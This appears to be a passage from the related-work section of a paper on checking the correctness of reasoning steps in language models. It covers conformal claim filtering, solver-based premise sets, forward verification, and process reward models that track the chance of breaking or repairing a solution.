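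*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes a system in which GPT-4o draws a graph of how the claims in an answer depend on one another. The system then removes doubtful claims so that the remaining ones are still supported. It sets its threshold for removal using problems with known labels, which guarantees a limit on how often the remaining claims contain an error. According to *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), this limit holds however poor the graph is. But the limit is an average over problems like those used to set the threshold, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular step is correct, and a strict threshold may remove a lot of correct reasoning.

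### Related methods from 2026

*SymboUQ* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of premises that closely match the ones compared here. Its system checks reasoning about spatial layouts by translating each claim into constraints for a formal solver. The *grounded* set contains the description of the scene and the earlier claims that follow from it. The *assumed* set adds every other earlier claim that the system can translate. Irrelevant text doesn't affect a formal solver's verdict, so if the two sets lead to different verdicts on a claim, the added unverified claims caused the difference.

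Yu and colleagues use the assumed set by default because it reveals when a solution contradicts itself. If the earlier claims are inconsistent, the system labels later ones "not evaluable". Otherwise it would accept every later claim, since anything follows from a contradiction. In their main results, they combine this check with several other signals to predict whether the final answer is right.

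The forward check in *BiVerify* (2026) resembles an ARES pass without the sampling. It takes claims in order and passes a claim if it holds in every case that satisfies the problem and the claims already verified. After a failure, the system stops treating later claims as reliably supported and uses the failed claim to guide a correction.

Corrections are a problem for any rule that rejects everything after the first error. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train a process reward model that estimates two probabilities for each step. The break probability a is the chance that the step introduces an error into a valid solution, and the repair probability b is the chance that it fixes an existing one. If g is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, then afterwards it is

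g′ = g × (1 − a) + (1 − g) × b.

After Alice's wrong sum, g might be 0.1. A next step with a = 0.05 and b = 0.02 leaves it at about 0.11, but one that recalculates the cost correctly, with b = 0.8, raises it to about 0.82. ARES can also give a corrected step a high score, since the given claims support it. Unlike ARES, Gan and colleagues' model keeps a single number for the whole solution, so an unrelated step written after an error gets a low score too. Their model did 5.6% better on average than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM when guiding a solver's search.

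How to label a step that follows an error is still a matter of convention. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a set of labelled reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as wrong if it uses an earlier error to reach a new conclusion, but as correct if it only restates the error. ARES would probably give both kinds of step a low score, because neither has any support without the false claim.
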